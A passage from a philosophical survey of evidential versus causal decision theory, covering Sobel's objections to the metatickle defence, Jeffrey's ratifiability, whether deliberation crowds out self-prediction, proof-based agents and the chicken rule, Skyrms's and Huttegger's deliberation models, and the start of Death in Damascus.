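Sobel argued that the defence can fail even if self-knowledge removes the whole correlation. In both the smoking case and Newcomb's problem, one act is *dominant*, meaning it is better whichever state holds. Once the correlation is gone, the dominant act has the higher evidential value whatever the probabilities of the states. Without a dominant act, which act has the higher value can depend on those probabilities, and deliberation can change them while removing the correlation.

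The man in the cinema example is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out, and his probability that there is any left is 0.02. Suppose going to the lobby is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there is none, and staying is worth −5 if there is popcorn and 0 if there is none. A causal agent values going at −9.6 and staying at −0.1, so he stays. But going is a sign of popcorn, so an evidential agent is at first inclined to go.

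When he notices this inclination, he becomes more confident that he will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. Suppose that by the end of his deliberation he has a probability of 0.98 for popcorn whether he goes or stays. His act is then no longer evidence about popcorn, which is what Eells wanted. But going now has a value of 9.6 and staying −4.9, so he goes to the lobby. Sobel thinks this is the wrong choice, because the man began with good reason to think there was no popcorn and has since learned only what he is inclined to do.

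Eells might object that the hidden signal on the screen makes the man less than fully rational. But Sobel notes that the same probabilities could arise if the cinema manager were a reliable predictor who stocked popcorn only when he expected to sell it. Nothing would then influence the man without his knowledge, and there would still be no dominant act.

Sobel's later paper *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles* (1991) extends the objection to what people hope for. Suppose a smoker knows whether she has the urge, but her sister doesn't know. If the sister ranks possibilities by how good they would be as news, she should hope the smoker abstains, because abstainers get cancer less often. If she cares about what smoking brings about, she should hope the smoker enjoys her cigarettes. The smoker's self-knowledge doesn't resolve this conflict for her sister.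 Sobel thinks such cases matter if a theory of rational choice should fit smoothly with a theory of what it is rational to want to be true.

Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, rejects causal theory partly because it separates what a person ought to do from what she ought to hope for. He also objects to its complexity, to what he regards as an arbitrary bias about time, and to its implication that in some situations every act would be irrational. Huttegger nevertheless lists him among the philosophers who found gaps or idealisations in the metatickle defence, so doubts about whether self-knowledge makes evidential and causal theory agree are not confined to supporters of causal theory.

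### Acting with integrity

Huttegger defends a limited version of Eells's conclusion. He says an agent acts with *integrity* if her choice depends only on her probabilities, her utilities and a decision rule she regards as correct. Suppose she has learned all she can about her beliefs and desires, and her act is still evidence about a state it doesn't affect. Then she must believe that something else influences her choice. She therefore doesn't regard herself as acting with integrity, and has to view her own conduct partly as an observer would.

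Huttegger doesn't think such a belief is irrational. An agent who can introspect all her beliefs and desires may still not fully know how she makes decisions. He claims only that evidential and causal decision theory agree in Newcomb's problem when the agent does act with integrity, which he considers the most natural setting for decision theory. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had made the stronger claim that, from the agent's own point of view, a present choice is never evidence about the past.

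The restriction matters most when the predictor knows more about the agent than she does. If his forecast depends only on the beliefs, desires and decision rule that she also knows, she can't learn anything new about it from her choice, so she takes both boxes, however good his record is. If he can also detect something hidden that affects her choice, his forecast and her choice may remain correlated after she accounts for all her self-knowledge. A causal agent in the same position also fails to act with integrity by her own standards, but she still takes both boxes.

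An evidential agent will take one box even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance among people with exactly her beliefs, desires and decision rule. If he is right about such people 51 percent of the time, whichever choice they make, taking one box is worth $510,000 to her and taking both is worth $491,000. The usual statement of the problem doesn't settle whether he is better than chance within this group, since it gives only his record among people in general.

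She must also be very confident that he has no such advantage. Suppose she thinks that he may detect a hidden factor and be right 90 percent of the time even among people just like her, and that otherwise he knows only what she knows. If she puts the probability that he detects such a factor above 1 in 800, then according to evidential theory she should take one box.

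## Knowing one's own choice in advance

Eells's argument fails if the predictor can detect something in the agent that bypasses her beliefs and desires. But a hidden factor that influences what she chooses must first influence what she decides:

```
prediction  ←  hidden factor  →  decision  →  act
```

If this diagram is complete, anyone who knows her decision learns nothing more about the prediction from her act. The decision plays the same role as the urge in the smoking case, but every influence on her choice passes through it, including those she doesn't feel. However, she would need to know her decision before she chose, which is impossible because she wouldn't have made it yet.

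### Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey's solution was for the agent to *suppose* that she has decided and to see how her options look then. An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best on the supposition that she has decided on it. To test an act, she supposes that she has finally decided on it and revises her probabilities to match. With the revised probabilities she calculates the evidential value of every option, including the ones she has supposedly rejected. Act A is ratifiable if, for every option B,

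V(A | she decides on A) ≥ V(B | she decides on A)

Jeffrey's slogan, as Sobel quotes it, was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

Consider a Newcomb predictor who correctly forecasts 90 percent of decisions. The agent may fail to carry out her decision, perhaps because her hand slips, but such slips are unrelated to the forecast. If she supposes she has decided on one box, her probability for the million is 0.9 whichever act she then performs. Taking one box is then worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1,001,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 901,000. If she supposes she has decided on both boxes, the probability is 0.1 for either act.

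| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing she has decided on one box | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| Supposing she has decided on both | 100,000 | 101,000 |

Whether she has settled on one box or both, she would rather take both, so taking both is the only ratifiable act. The test never compares 900,000 with 101,000. Those figures differ because of what each decision indicates about the box, and within either row that information is already fixed.

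The test also gives the usual verdict that smoking is rational, and the agent doesn't have to introspect her urges. Suppose the cancer rates of 0.674 and 0.226 apply to people who have decided to smoke and people who have decided to abstain. If she has decided to smoke, smoking is worth −57.4 and abstaining −67.4. If she has decided to abstain, smoking is worth −12.6 and abstaining −22.6. Smoking is better in both cases, so it is the only ratifiable act. An agent who relied on noticing her urge needed to be right about 98 times in 100 to reach the same conclusion.

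Sobel describes Jeffrey's proposal as a revision of evidential theory, whereas Eells had defended the theory. Jeffrey replaced the rule of maximising evidential value with one of making ratifiable decisions. The new rule was attractive because it doesn't mention causes, but it treats decisions as distinct from acts and prior to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce has argued that the motivation for ratifiability still depends on causal ideas, and therefore that the resulting theory isn't purely evidential.

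The encyclopedia also includes an objection to judging a decision by the value of the act decided on. Driving through a flooded stretch of road may have a high value because it is the quickest way home, but *deciding* to drive through it may have a low value because the water may be deep enough to swamp the car before it gets across.

### Predictors who foresee slips

The calculation for Newcomb's problem assumed that the forecast tracks the decision. Suppose instead that the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do, including any slip from her decision, and is right 90 percent of the time whatever she has decided. Whichever decision she has made, taking one box is now worth 900,000 and taking both is worth 101,000, so taking one box becomes the only ratifiable act.

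A small chance that the predictor can foresee slips is enough to reverse the verdict. If the agent gives that possibility probability q, and otherwise believes that he tracks only decisions, then given that she has decided on both boxes, taking one is worth 100,000 + 800,000q. This exceeds 101,000 once q is above 1 in 800. The threshold is the same as for a hidden factor that Eells's agent can't introspect, because a foreseeable slip provides evidence about the forecast beyond what her decision provides.

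Jeffrey came to see the problem by considering the prisoner's dilemma. In his original version, each prisoner treats his decision, but not any slip in carrying it out, as a sign of what the other will do. If he supposes that he has decided to inform, he expects four years in prison for informing and ten for staying silent. If he supposes that he has decided to stay silent, he expects to go free if he informs and to serve one year if he stays silent. Informing is therefore the only ratifiable act, and Jeffrey thought it was the right one.

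Bas van Fraassen's version, in which the two men tend to slip together, gives the opposite result. By the earlier calculation, a prisoner who has decided to inform expects a shorter sentence if he slips and stays silent. With the same slip rates, a prisoner who has decided to stay silent expects about one year if he does and 3.6 years if he slips and informs. Silence is therefore the only ratifiable act, but Jeffrey still thought the prisoner should inform. He had defended ratifiability in 1981. In 1983, while finishing the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, he wrote that it gave the right solutions in many of the troublesome cases but "(alas!) not all".

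Sobel doubts that van Fraassen's case is plausible. The test supposes a *final* decision, so a change of mind doesn't count as a slip. That leaves events like a stroke or a truck accident, and it is hard to see why these should happen to one prisoner exactly when they happen to the other. Sobel thinks the man in the cinema is a better counterexample. If this man has decided to go for popcorn but fails to get there, the cause is probably an accident unrelated to popcorn. He should therefore expect popcorn to be available whether or not he gets there, so going is ratifiable.

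Now suppose he has decided to stay. If he finds himself going anyway, the hidden signal on the screen has probably moved him, so there is popcorn, and going is worth 9.6. Staying is worth about 0, because if he stays there is almost certainly no popcorn. So staying is not ratifiable, although he began with excellent reason to believe the popcorn had sold out.

The example assumes that a person can voluntarily walk to the lobby after making a final decision not to. Sobel accepts this because he thinks a decision precedes every deliberate act but not every intentional one. Someone who denied it would say that the man must have changed his mind, so his decision to stay wasn't final and the test never applied. But this reply covers only influences that work through the mind, so it doesn't address a Newcomb predictor who can foresee a clumsy hand movement.

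### Supposing the act itself

Abram Demski, who studies decision theory for artificial agents, later proposed a rule that doesn't rely on slips. The agent supposes that she *performs* a given act, revises her probabilities, and then compares her options causally, using the revised probabilities for everything her act doesn't influence. The act passes if no other option does better on that supposition. Demski recognised this as a form of ratifiability, which Paul Weirich and William Harper had defined in much the same way in the mid-1980s as part of causal theory.

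In Newcomb's problem, an agent who supposes that she takes one box gives the million a probability of 0.9, and she keeps that probability fixed while she compares her options. The four values are the same as in the table above, and only taking both boxes passes. Under this rule, however, the values stay the same even if the predictor foresees slips, because the agent never asks what a slip would indicate. The rule also works for van Fraassen's prisoners. A prisoner who supposes that he informs expects the other to inform too, and so prefers informing, which gets him four years instead of ten. If he supposes that he stays silent, he expects the other to stay silent, and would still rather inform.

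The cinema case is harder. If the man supposes that he goes, popcorn is likely, and going beats staying by 9.6 to −4.9. If he supposes that he stays, popcorn is very unlikely, and staying beats going by about 0 to −10. Both acts pass, so he needs a way to choose between them. Demski considered applying causal theory to the acts that pass, but found no satisfactory answer about which probabilities to use then. The man's initial probabilities favour staying. J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett have each proposed choosing the act that beats its rival by the larger margin on the supposition that one performs it. Those margins are 14.5 for going and about 10 for staying, so under their proposal he should go to the lobby. In other problems, such as Death in Damascus, no act passes.

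### When the agent is certain

Jeffrey's test requires a value for each act on the supposition that the agent has decided on a different one. If she is certain that she will carry out her decision, the probability that she takes both boxes after deciding to take only one is zero. The figure of 901,000 is then undefined, because it uses probabilities conditional on a combination she considers impossible. The test works only for an agent who thinks she might slip, and its verdict then depends on what she believes about slips, even if she expects one only once in a million decisions.

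This problem is severe for a deterministic computer program. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* points out that a sufficiently accurate description of such a program and its surroundings gives probability zero to every act except the one the program will perform. A program that used this description to choose could not assign an evidential value to any other act.

One remedy is to make the program act at random rarely, say once in a thousand choices, so that every act has a positive probability. Suppose that the program knows its own policy and is uncertain only about the random step. An act contrary to the policy is then evidence only that the random step occurred. If a Newcomb predictor knows the policy but can't foresee the random numbers, the evidential program takes both boxes, because the probability of the million is the same for either act. If the predictor can also foresee the random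 numbers, the correlation returns and the program takes one box. As with Jeffrey's slips, the result depends on whether the predictor can foresee the randomness.

According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, adding uncertainty only partly solves the problem, because an act's value would still depend on whatever caused the program to perform it, such as the cosmic rays in the paper's example.

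### Can a deliberating agent predict herself?

Some philosophers have argued that a deliberating agent shouldn't assign any probabilities, including zero or one, to the acts she is considering. Wolfgang Spohn defended this view in 1977, and Isaac Levi summed it up as the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction. If they are right, P(A) has no value while the agent deliberates, so the ratio that defines P(S | A) is undefined and every evidential calculation in Newcomb's problem rests on a mistake.

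Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguished a weak thesis from a strong one. On the weak thesis, a deliberating agent doesn't give any of her options a probability of zero or one. On the strong thesis, she gives them no probabilities at all. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that even the weak thesis needs adjusting, because a probability of zero doesn't always mean impossibility. In an infinite series of fair coin tosses, the proportion of heads settles at one half with probability one, but other outcomes are logically possible. Levi held that deliberation requires each option to remain a serious possibility for the agent.

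Levi's main argument for the strong thesis concerns betting. Suppose an agent who prefers tea to coffee is choosing between them, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she chooses tea. She can accept the bet and then choose tea, so she gains at any price below $10. Her betting odds are therefore those of someone who is certain she will choose tea, and if betting odds measure belief, she is certain. Coffee is then no longer a serious possibility, and by the weak thesis it is no longer among her options. The same reasoning eliminates every inferior option in every decision, which would leave a theory of rational choice with nothing to rule out. Levi concludes that she should have no probabilities for tea and coffee while she is choosing between them.

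Rabinowicz objects that the agent's willingness to take the bet together with choosing tea doesn't show that she would take the bet on its own. If she has any doubt that she will go on to choose tea, she may be wary of paying nearly $10 for the bet. Levi answers that in his example the combination is itself an option, so if she chooses it, she gets both parts. A bet "on its own" would suit someone who is waiting to see what she will do rather than deliberating.

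Joyce questions using bets to measure an agent's probabilities for her own acts, because betting on an act can change how likely it is, just as a thermometer can change the temperature of the liquid it measures. He concludes that an agent may assign probabilities to her acts as long as nobody tries to infer them from her betting odds. Levi accepts that his argument depends on equating these probabilities with betting odds. He allows that an agent could coherently have probabilities of some other kind for her acts, but considers them useless in deliberation because they couldn't be used to calculate expected values.

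This last claim is partly right even for evidential theory. The probability of the million given that the Newcomb agent takes one box can be 0.9 whether she thinks she is 10 percent or 90 percent likely to take one box. The formula requires the act to have a probability above zero, but the size of that probability needn't affect the act's value. It does matter when the agent treats her own inclination as evidence about the world, as the man in the cinema does when he grows more confident of popcorn.

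Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis and argues that probabilities for one's own options have many theoretical uses. He also points out that if the thesis were true, gaps in people's probabilities would be common, because people deliberate constantly. These gaps would threaten the ratio definition of conditional probability and much else in Bayesian theory. An evidential theorist could avoid the problem with the ratio definition by treating P(S | A) as basic. This would also formally handle acts of probability zero, but she would still have to explain where the value of P(S | A) comes from. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), a reply published alongside Hájek's paper, accepts some of his criticisms but argues that he overlooked the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it.

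### Ramsey's "ultimate contingency"

Frank Ramsey wrote that "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) develops this into the view that a deliberating agent treats her free acts as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects. On this view, smoking is evidence of the lesion for the smoker's doctor but not for the smoker herself. She doesn't need to know her urge or her desires to screen off the correlation, because it doesn't hold from her point of view as she deliberates. Price thinks the tickle defence is right about the result but wrong to try to explain away each correlation separately.

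Price tests which correlations an agent may ignore by supposing that a random device assigns people to the available acts. In the smoking example, both groups would then get cancer equally often, so smoking would be the better choice, as it is for the causal agent. A Newcomb predictor who relies on people's traits would do no better than chance at forecasting the device, so taking one box would be worth 500,000 and taking both 501,000. But if the predictor is a seer who foresees even random choices and is right 99 percent of the time, the figures are 990,000 and 11,000. Price recommends taking both boxes with the first predictor and one box with the seer.

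One view is that an agent should regard her choice as if a random device had made it because doing so is part of seeing herself as free. Christopher Hitchcock calls it a useful fiction. Price looks for a reason in the agent's special authority over what she will do. Saying "I promise" makes the statement true, and a deliberating agent's belief about what she will do can make itself true in a similar way. Evidence about her past cannot make a claim about her choice true, so she can set it aside.

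Price supports this with an argument from Michael Dummett's work on whether anyone could bring about the past. Suppose an agent thinks her act would make some earlier event have happened, but she can find out before acting whether it did. She could then learn that it didn't happen and perform the act anyway, which would refute the supposed connection. Price applies the same reasoning to the earlier causes of an act. If the agent knew of a state that was going to make her smoke, she could abstain. He concludes that while she deliberates, she can't regard her act as correlated with anything she could in principle know before she decides.

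The argument is convincing against a connection supposed to hold without exception, but weaker against a statistical one. In the smoking example, 82 percent of people with the lesion smoke and 18 percent abstain. A smoker who learns that she has the lesion and then abstains has joined the 18 percent, which is consistent with both figures. Price's conclusion also covers states that the agent could discover but hasn't. A brain scan could reveal the lesion, so by his argument she may ignore the correlation even if nobody has scanned her and she can't tell whether she has the urge. Eells at least required her to know something about herself. If she believes that 0.674 and 0.226 are the cancer rates among people who deliberated just as she is, the existence of a scan is not an obvious reason to think that her own choice is different.

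Some correlations might survive deliberation because they concern states that she *cannot* discover before choosing. Price would count these correlations as causal. In his view, saying that an act causes an outcome just means that the outcome depends on the act from the deliberating agent's standpoint. If the seer's forecast still depends on her choice in that sense, her choice affects the contents of the box. Demski similarly suggested that an agent must treat an event as an effect of her act if learning of the event would change the probability she gives to the act.

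Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, illustrate this with an example from Dummett. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it rational for him to go on saying it. Price and Liu add a cost of two pence per "Click!", which turns the case into a Newcomb problem. A causal theorist may call the payment irrational because causes never come later than their effects, but she then has to explain why that rule should govern what people do. If she instead defines a cause as whatever it is rational to use as a means, she has to settle what is rational before she can say what causes what. This dilemma shows that the word "cause" can't settle the dispute by itself, but it doesn't show that saying "Click!" affects the man's post.

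### Acts as interventions

Causal models offer a more precise way to treat an act as independent of its past. Judea Pearl's method is to cut every arrow that leads into the act, set the act by hand, and follow the remaining arrows forward. For the smoking example the diagram becomes:

```
cancer  ←  lesion  →  urge        smoking
```

Setting "smoking" to yes or no leaves the probability of cancer at 0.45. This is an *intervention*, which differs from learning that someone smokes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sensible person at the edge of a cliff. If we learned that she had jumped, we might infer that she had a parachute. But when she considers jumping, she shouldn't suppose that she would have one if she jumped.

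Calculating with an intervention also avoids the problem of certainty. The calculation doesn't divide by the probability of the act, so it gives a result even for an act the agent is sure not to perform.

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour explained in 1994 how an act in a decision problem can be an intervention in a causal model. If the agent believes that her choice is an intervention, even an evidential calculation should use the diagram with the arrows into her choice removed, and evidential and causal decision theory then agree. The remaining dispute is over the factual question of whether anything in her past influences the choice in a way that also bears on the outcome. A smoker who believes that a lesion influences people's decisions, including her own, has reason to doubt that her choice is an intervention. Hitchcock answers that she should pretend it is. That gives her the causal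 verdict, but it relies on pretence to screen off the correlation, which self-knowledge was supposed to do.

The result also depends on the model. In 2012 Spohn, who had denied that agents should assign probabilities to their options, proposed a model of Newcomb's problem that separates the decision from its execution. He argued that causal decision theory itself recommends taking one box under this model.

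It may be unclear where to make the cut in a computer program. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* observes that an accurate model of a program contains transistors but no single item labelled "the act". One can draw a boundary around some of the transistors and treat them as a unit, but this may discard relevant information. For example, if some choices take more computation than others, the machine might overheat while working one out, and a model that treats the act as a single adjustable item could miss this.

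### Programs that can prove what they will do

Some theorists have studied programs that choose by looking for proofs, without probabilities or a causal diagram. Such a program has a complete description of itself and its situation. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I do this, I will get that much" and picks the act with the best proven result.

Suppose the program can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it first finds a proof that it will take the $5. The statement "I take the $10" is then provably false. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false first part is true whatever its second part is, so the program can also prove "if I take the $10, I will get $0". It compares $0 with $5 and takes the $5, as it had proved it would. Löb's theorem implies that some programs of this design can find such proofs. This program can prove any value for the alternative, whereas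 an evidential agent who is certain of her act has no value for it.

The *chicken rule* blocks these proofs. Before it compares its options, the program searches for a proof that it will take some particular act. If it finds one, it immediately takes a different act. A proof that it will take the $5 would therefore cause it to take the $10. By tracing the program's steps, one could then also prove that it takes the $10, so the proof system would be inconsistent. If the system is consistent, the search finds no such proof, and the program goes on to compare the two notes without having proved which one it will take.

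*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes the related claim that a free agent's choice can't always be predicted, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she doesn't choose at random. The chicken rule illustrates this for forecasts that reach the program as proofs before it chooses. Other forecasts can still succeed. Someone can find out which note the program takes by running a copy of it in private, or by assuming that its proof system is consistent and reasoning from there. A Newcomb predictor could use either method to fill the box, and the program would still be unable to prove what he had predicted.

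## Deliberation as a source of self-knowledge

Eells's argument works only if the agent knows her beliefs and desires when she chooses. Huttegger thinks its most glaring gap is that it doesn't explain how she comes to know them. She may find out by thinking the decision over, an idea Eells developed in 1984. As Sobel describes it, a fully rational agent calculates the evidential value of each option and begins to lean towards one. She then recalculates, taking that inclination into account, and repeats this until her inclinations, probabilities and values stop changing. Eells argued that by then her acts would be evidence only about things she believes they influence.

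Deliberation can give the agent in Newcomb's problem new information because her inclination is itself evidence. If she notices that she is leaning towards taking only the opaque box, she has some reason to believe that the predictor foresaw this and put the million in it. Her new probability for the million can change the values of her options, which can change her inclination, and so on. The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out this feedback loop and asked where it leads. That depends on how small the correlation between her act and the million has to become, and on what makes it shrink.

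### How small the correlation must become

Let M be the proposition that the million is in the opaque box. The evidential values of the two options are:

V(one box) = 1,000,000 × P(M | one box)

V(two boxes) = 1,000,000 × P(M | two boxes) + 1,000

Subtracting the second line from the first and dividing by a million shows that taking both boxes has the higher value only if

P(M | one box) − P(M | two boxes) < 0.001

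The rest of this section calls the left side of this inequality the gap. With a predictor who is right nine times in ten, the gap starts at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so self-knowledge has to shrink it to 1/800 of that size. Removing 99 percent would leave a gap of 0.008, and taking one box would still be worth $7,000 more.

The choice depends only on the gap between the two probabilities. An agent takes both boxes whether they are 0.9 and 0.8995 or 0.1 and 0.0995. Khan's general rule for problems of this form is that the threshold equals the sure sum divided by the uncertain prize. If the transparent box held $100,000, the agent would take both boxes whenever the gap was below 0.1.

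### Skyrms's model

Skyrms published his model in 1982. According to Harper's *Dynamic Deliberation*, Skyrms began his work on the subject by comparing agents who deliberate by evidential theory with those who deliberate by causal theory. Let x be the agent's current probability that she will take both boxes. The model makes two assumptions about how x and the gap change as she thinks.

The first is a law of motion by which x rises while taking both boxes has the higher evidential value, falls while it has the lower, and stays the same if the values are equal. This makes sense for an agent who expects to do whatever looks best when she finishes thinking, and whose best estimate of how things will look then is how they look now.

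The second assumption is that the gap depends on x. It is widest when the agent is undecided and shrinks continuously to zero as x approaches zero or one. Skyrms was trying to express Eells and Jeffrey's belief that an agent who has nearly finished deliberating is nearly certain what she will do and by then knows what she could have learned from her act.

Near-certainty about her act wouldn't by itself make the two conditional probabilities equal. Suppose the agent keeps the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and is 99.9 percent sure that she will take one box. She gives the million a probability of 0.899. Learning that she takes one box would barely change that probability, but learning that she takes both would lower it to 0.1. If the two conditional probabilities stay fixed, deliberation leads her to take one box from almost any starting point. Skyrms's second assumption is therefore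 a concession to Eells. Under it, as she becomes more certain of her act, she also learns more about the beliefs and desires behind it, until even an unexpected act would reveal nothing new about what the predictor saw.

Even with this concession, the agent usually doesn't end up taking both boxes. For illustration, let the gap be 3.2x(1 − x). This is zero when x is 0 or 1, and 0.8 when x is 0.5, as it should be for an undecided agent facing a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time.

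| Probability of taking both (x) | Gap | Option with the higher value | Direction of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.0003 | Both boxes, by $680 | Rises |
| 0.999 | 0.0032 | One box, by $2,197 | Falls |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | One box, by $799,000 | Falls |
| 0.01 | 0.0317 | One box, by $30,680 | Falls |
| 0.001 | 0.0032 | One box, by $2,197 | Falls |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | Both boxes, by $680 | Rises |

The gap equals 0.001 when x is about 0.0003 and when x is about 0.9997. Between these points, taking one box has the higher value, so x falls. Below 0.0003, taking both has the higher value, so x rises. An agent who starts anywhere above zero and below about 0.9997 therefore settles near 0.0003, or roughly one chance in 3,200 of taking both boxes. Even an agent who starts out 99.9 percent sure of taking both becomes almost certain to take one. Only an agent who starts above 0.9997 becomes certain of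 taking both.

Skyrms wrote that an agent in this position is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". These doubts keep x from reaching zero. As she approaches certainty that she will take one box, her act loses its value as evidence, and the extra $1,000 begins to tempt her. If she gives in even slightly, the correlation returns and she prefers one box again.

The figures 0.0003 and 0.9997 are specific to this illustration, but any gap that is wide in the middle and shrinks continuously to zero at both ends must equal 0.001 at some point on each side. If the gap shrank much faster, say as 0.8 × (4x(1 − x))⁵, the agent would settle at about 0.07, and she would have to start above about 0.93 to end up taking both boxes. Someone who began undecided would still move towards one box. Skyrms found similar problems in other models of evidential deliberation.

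Causal deliberation doesn't have this difficulty. A causal agent may also change her mind about whether the million is there as she notices her inclinations, but taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more to her, so x rises to one. According to Huttegger, an evidential agent who stops at Skyrms's resting point could arguably take either option, since both have the same value. Causal theory says taking one box is wrong, so the two theories still disagree.

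### Eells's appeal to urgency

Eells replied in 1984. He kept the assumption that the correlation disappears as the agent becomes certain of her act, but gave up the law of motion. In his model, agents also differ in how urgently they want to reach a decision. An agent who wants to finish will avoid indecision late in deliberation, so she won't stay at a point where both acts remain open. Eells argued that she would end up taking both boxes.

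Huttegger objects that this changes the theory Eells was defending. Evidential theory evaluates acts by the agent's probabilities and utilities, which don't describe whether she rushes or procrastinates. If how quickly she deliberates helps determine what she chooses, she is following a new theory of deliberation that includes parts of evidential theory. Even if the new theory agrees with causal theory, evidential theory may not. Khan accepts this objection.

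Eells could try to answer this objection by including the disutility of delay in the agent's utilities. If she assigns −5 to waiting another minute, that is an ordinary preference. But by the time she chooses, the minute has lowered the utility of both options equally, so it can't make one better than the other.

Huttegger also doubts that urgency would favour two boxes over one. In the illustration above, an agent who loses patience exactly at the resting point faces two options of equal value. If she loses patience slightly above that point, taking one box looks better, and if slightly below, taking both looks better. Her impatience therefore gives her a reason to choose soon but not to take both boxes.

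### A correlation that fades by itself

Huttegger's own solution keeps Skyrms's law of motion but replaces his second assumption. He argues that Skyrms was wrong to equate the end of deliberation with certainty about one's act. An agent might learn everything she can about her beliefs and desires and still be undecided, and in that case her act should no longer be evidence about the box. In Skyrms's model, by contrast, she ends deliberation certain of her act but with a gap of 0.001 still in place, and she cannot close it because the gap changes only when x does.

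In Huttegger's model the two conditional probabilities move by themselves, whatever x is doing:

- P(M | two boxes) rises while it is below P(M | one box), and falls while it is above it.
- P(M | one box) falls while it is above P(M | two boxes), and rises while it is below it.
- Once the two are equal, they stay equal.

He calls these rules the "independence dynamics". They represent the agent's growing knowledge of her own attitudes, which permanently removes the correlation, step by step.

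For illustration, suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of reflection.

| Rounds of reflection | Gap | Option with the higher value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | One box, by $799,000 |
| 3 | 0.1 | One box, by $99,000 |
| 6 | 0.0125 | One box, by $11,500 |
| 9 | 0.0016 | One box, by $563 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | Both boxes, by $219 |
| 13 | 0.0001 | Both boxes, by $902 |

For the first nine rounds, the agent grows more confident that she will take one box, just as she would in Skyrms's model. By the tenth, the gap has fallen below 0.001 and taking both has the higher value. Its advantage then grows towards $1,000, so x keeps rising until she is certain that she will take both.

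The same reasoning applies wherever she starts. A gap above 0.001 shrinks until it falls below that figure, and a gap already below it stays there. If taking both boxes were better evidence of the million than taking one, the gap would be negative and taking both would have the higher value from the start. In each case she reaches a stage after which taking both always looks better, and the law of motion then leads her to take both. The exception is an agent who is certain from the beginning that she will take one box, since many versions of the law leave a probability of zero unchanged.

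An agent in this model also passes through a point where her options have equal value, but she doesn't stop there. Huttegger asks why a rational person should stop thinking at that point if her act is still correlated with the contents of the box, since she may have more to learn. If she did stop, the slightest further weakening of the correlation would make taking both boxes better, and she would start deliberating again. Skyrms's resting point is stable only if nothing except a change in x can alter the difference in value between the options.

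Huttegger first considers a simple version in which P(M | one box) and P(M | two boxes) always add up to one. There the agent ends up certain that she will take both boxes and gives the million a probability of one half, which is odd for someone who thinks the predictor is usually right. He shows that the one-half probability results from the simplification. If the two probabilities can vary separately, she still ends up taking both boxes, but her final probability for the million can be anything, depending on further assumptions. One plausible assumption is that she becomes certain that the opaque box is empty as she becomes certain of taking both. Khan points out that her final probability affects only how lucky she expects to be, since she takes both boxes anyway.

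### How much the model establishes

The result guarantees where deliberation ends, but getting there may take a long time. In the early rounds, differences of hundreds of thousands of dollars push x towards zero, and later a difference of at most $1,000 has to bring it back. In a common version of the law, the logarithm of her odds of taking both boxes changes in proportion to the difference in value. If she starts undecided and the gap halves each round, she won't be back at even odds until about round 1,150. Yet taking both boxes has the higher evidential value from the tenth round on, so for more than a thousand rounds she would predict that she will take one box even though taking both is the better option by her own theory.

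This happens because the model's two parts are in tension. The law of motion suits an agent who treats the current values of her options as her best estimate of their final values. But Huttegger also assumes that she expects the correlation to be gone when she finishes deliberating. If so, she can work out at the start that taking both boxes will look better at the end, and she has no reason to grow confident that she will take only one. His conclusion still stands, since an agent with that foresight would settle on two boxes sooner, but the problem suggests that expecting to lose the correlation matters more than how she loses it.

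The model assumes this loss and doesn't derive it. Huttegger recognises that deliberation won't always remove the correlation. It may repeat itself without producing information. The predictor may also know something about how she makes decisions that she can't discover by thinking, in which case she isn't acting with integrity in his sense. If the gap levelled off at 0.01, taking one box would stay $9,000 better and she would end up almost certain to take it. But the correlation needn't vanish completely for her to take both boxes, since she would still do so if the gap levelled off at 0.0005.

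So the model answers Skyrms but does little to answer Eells's critics. Skyrms had argued that evidential deliberation can lead an agent to take one box even if Eells is right about what self-knowledge does. Huttegger shows that this result depended on tying the correlation to the agent's confidence in her choice. Someone who doubts that introspection covers every connection between the predictor's evidence and the agent's act will have the same doubt about the independence dynamics.

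### Death in Damascus

Khan grants Huttegger's assumptions and applies them to Death in Damascus, a problem in which neither act is better in every state. Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) traces the problem to the 1978 paper in which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced causal decision theory. Skyrms used a case of the same form, about a "mean demon", in his 1982 paper.

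In Khan's version, a woman in Damascus meets Death, who tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written the name of a city in his appointment book, and she will die only if she is there. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death reliably predicts where she will be. Surviving is worth 10 to her and dying is worth 0, and fleeing lowers either value by 1.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
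|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

An evidential agent who hasn't deliberated in Skyrms's or Huttegger's way can easily decide to stay. If Death is right 99 percent of the time, staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing is worth −0.9, because she will almost certainly die either way and staying spares her the journey.

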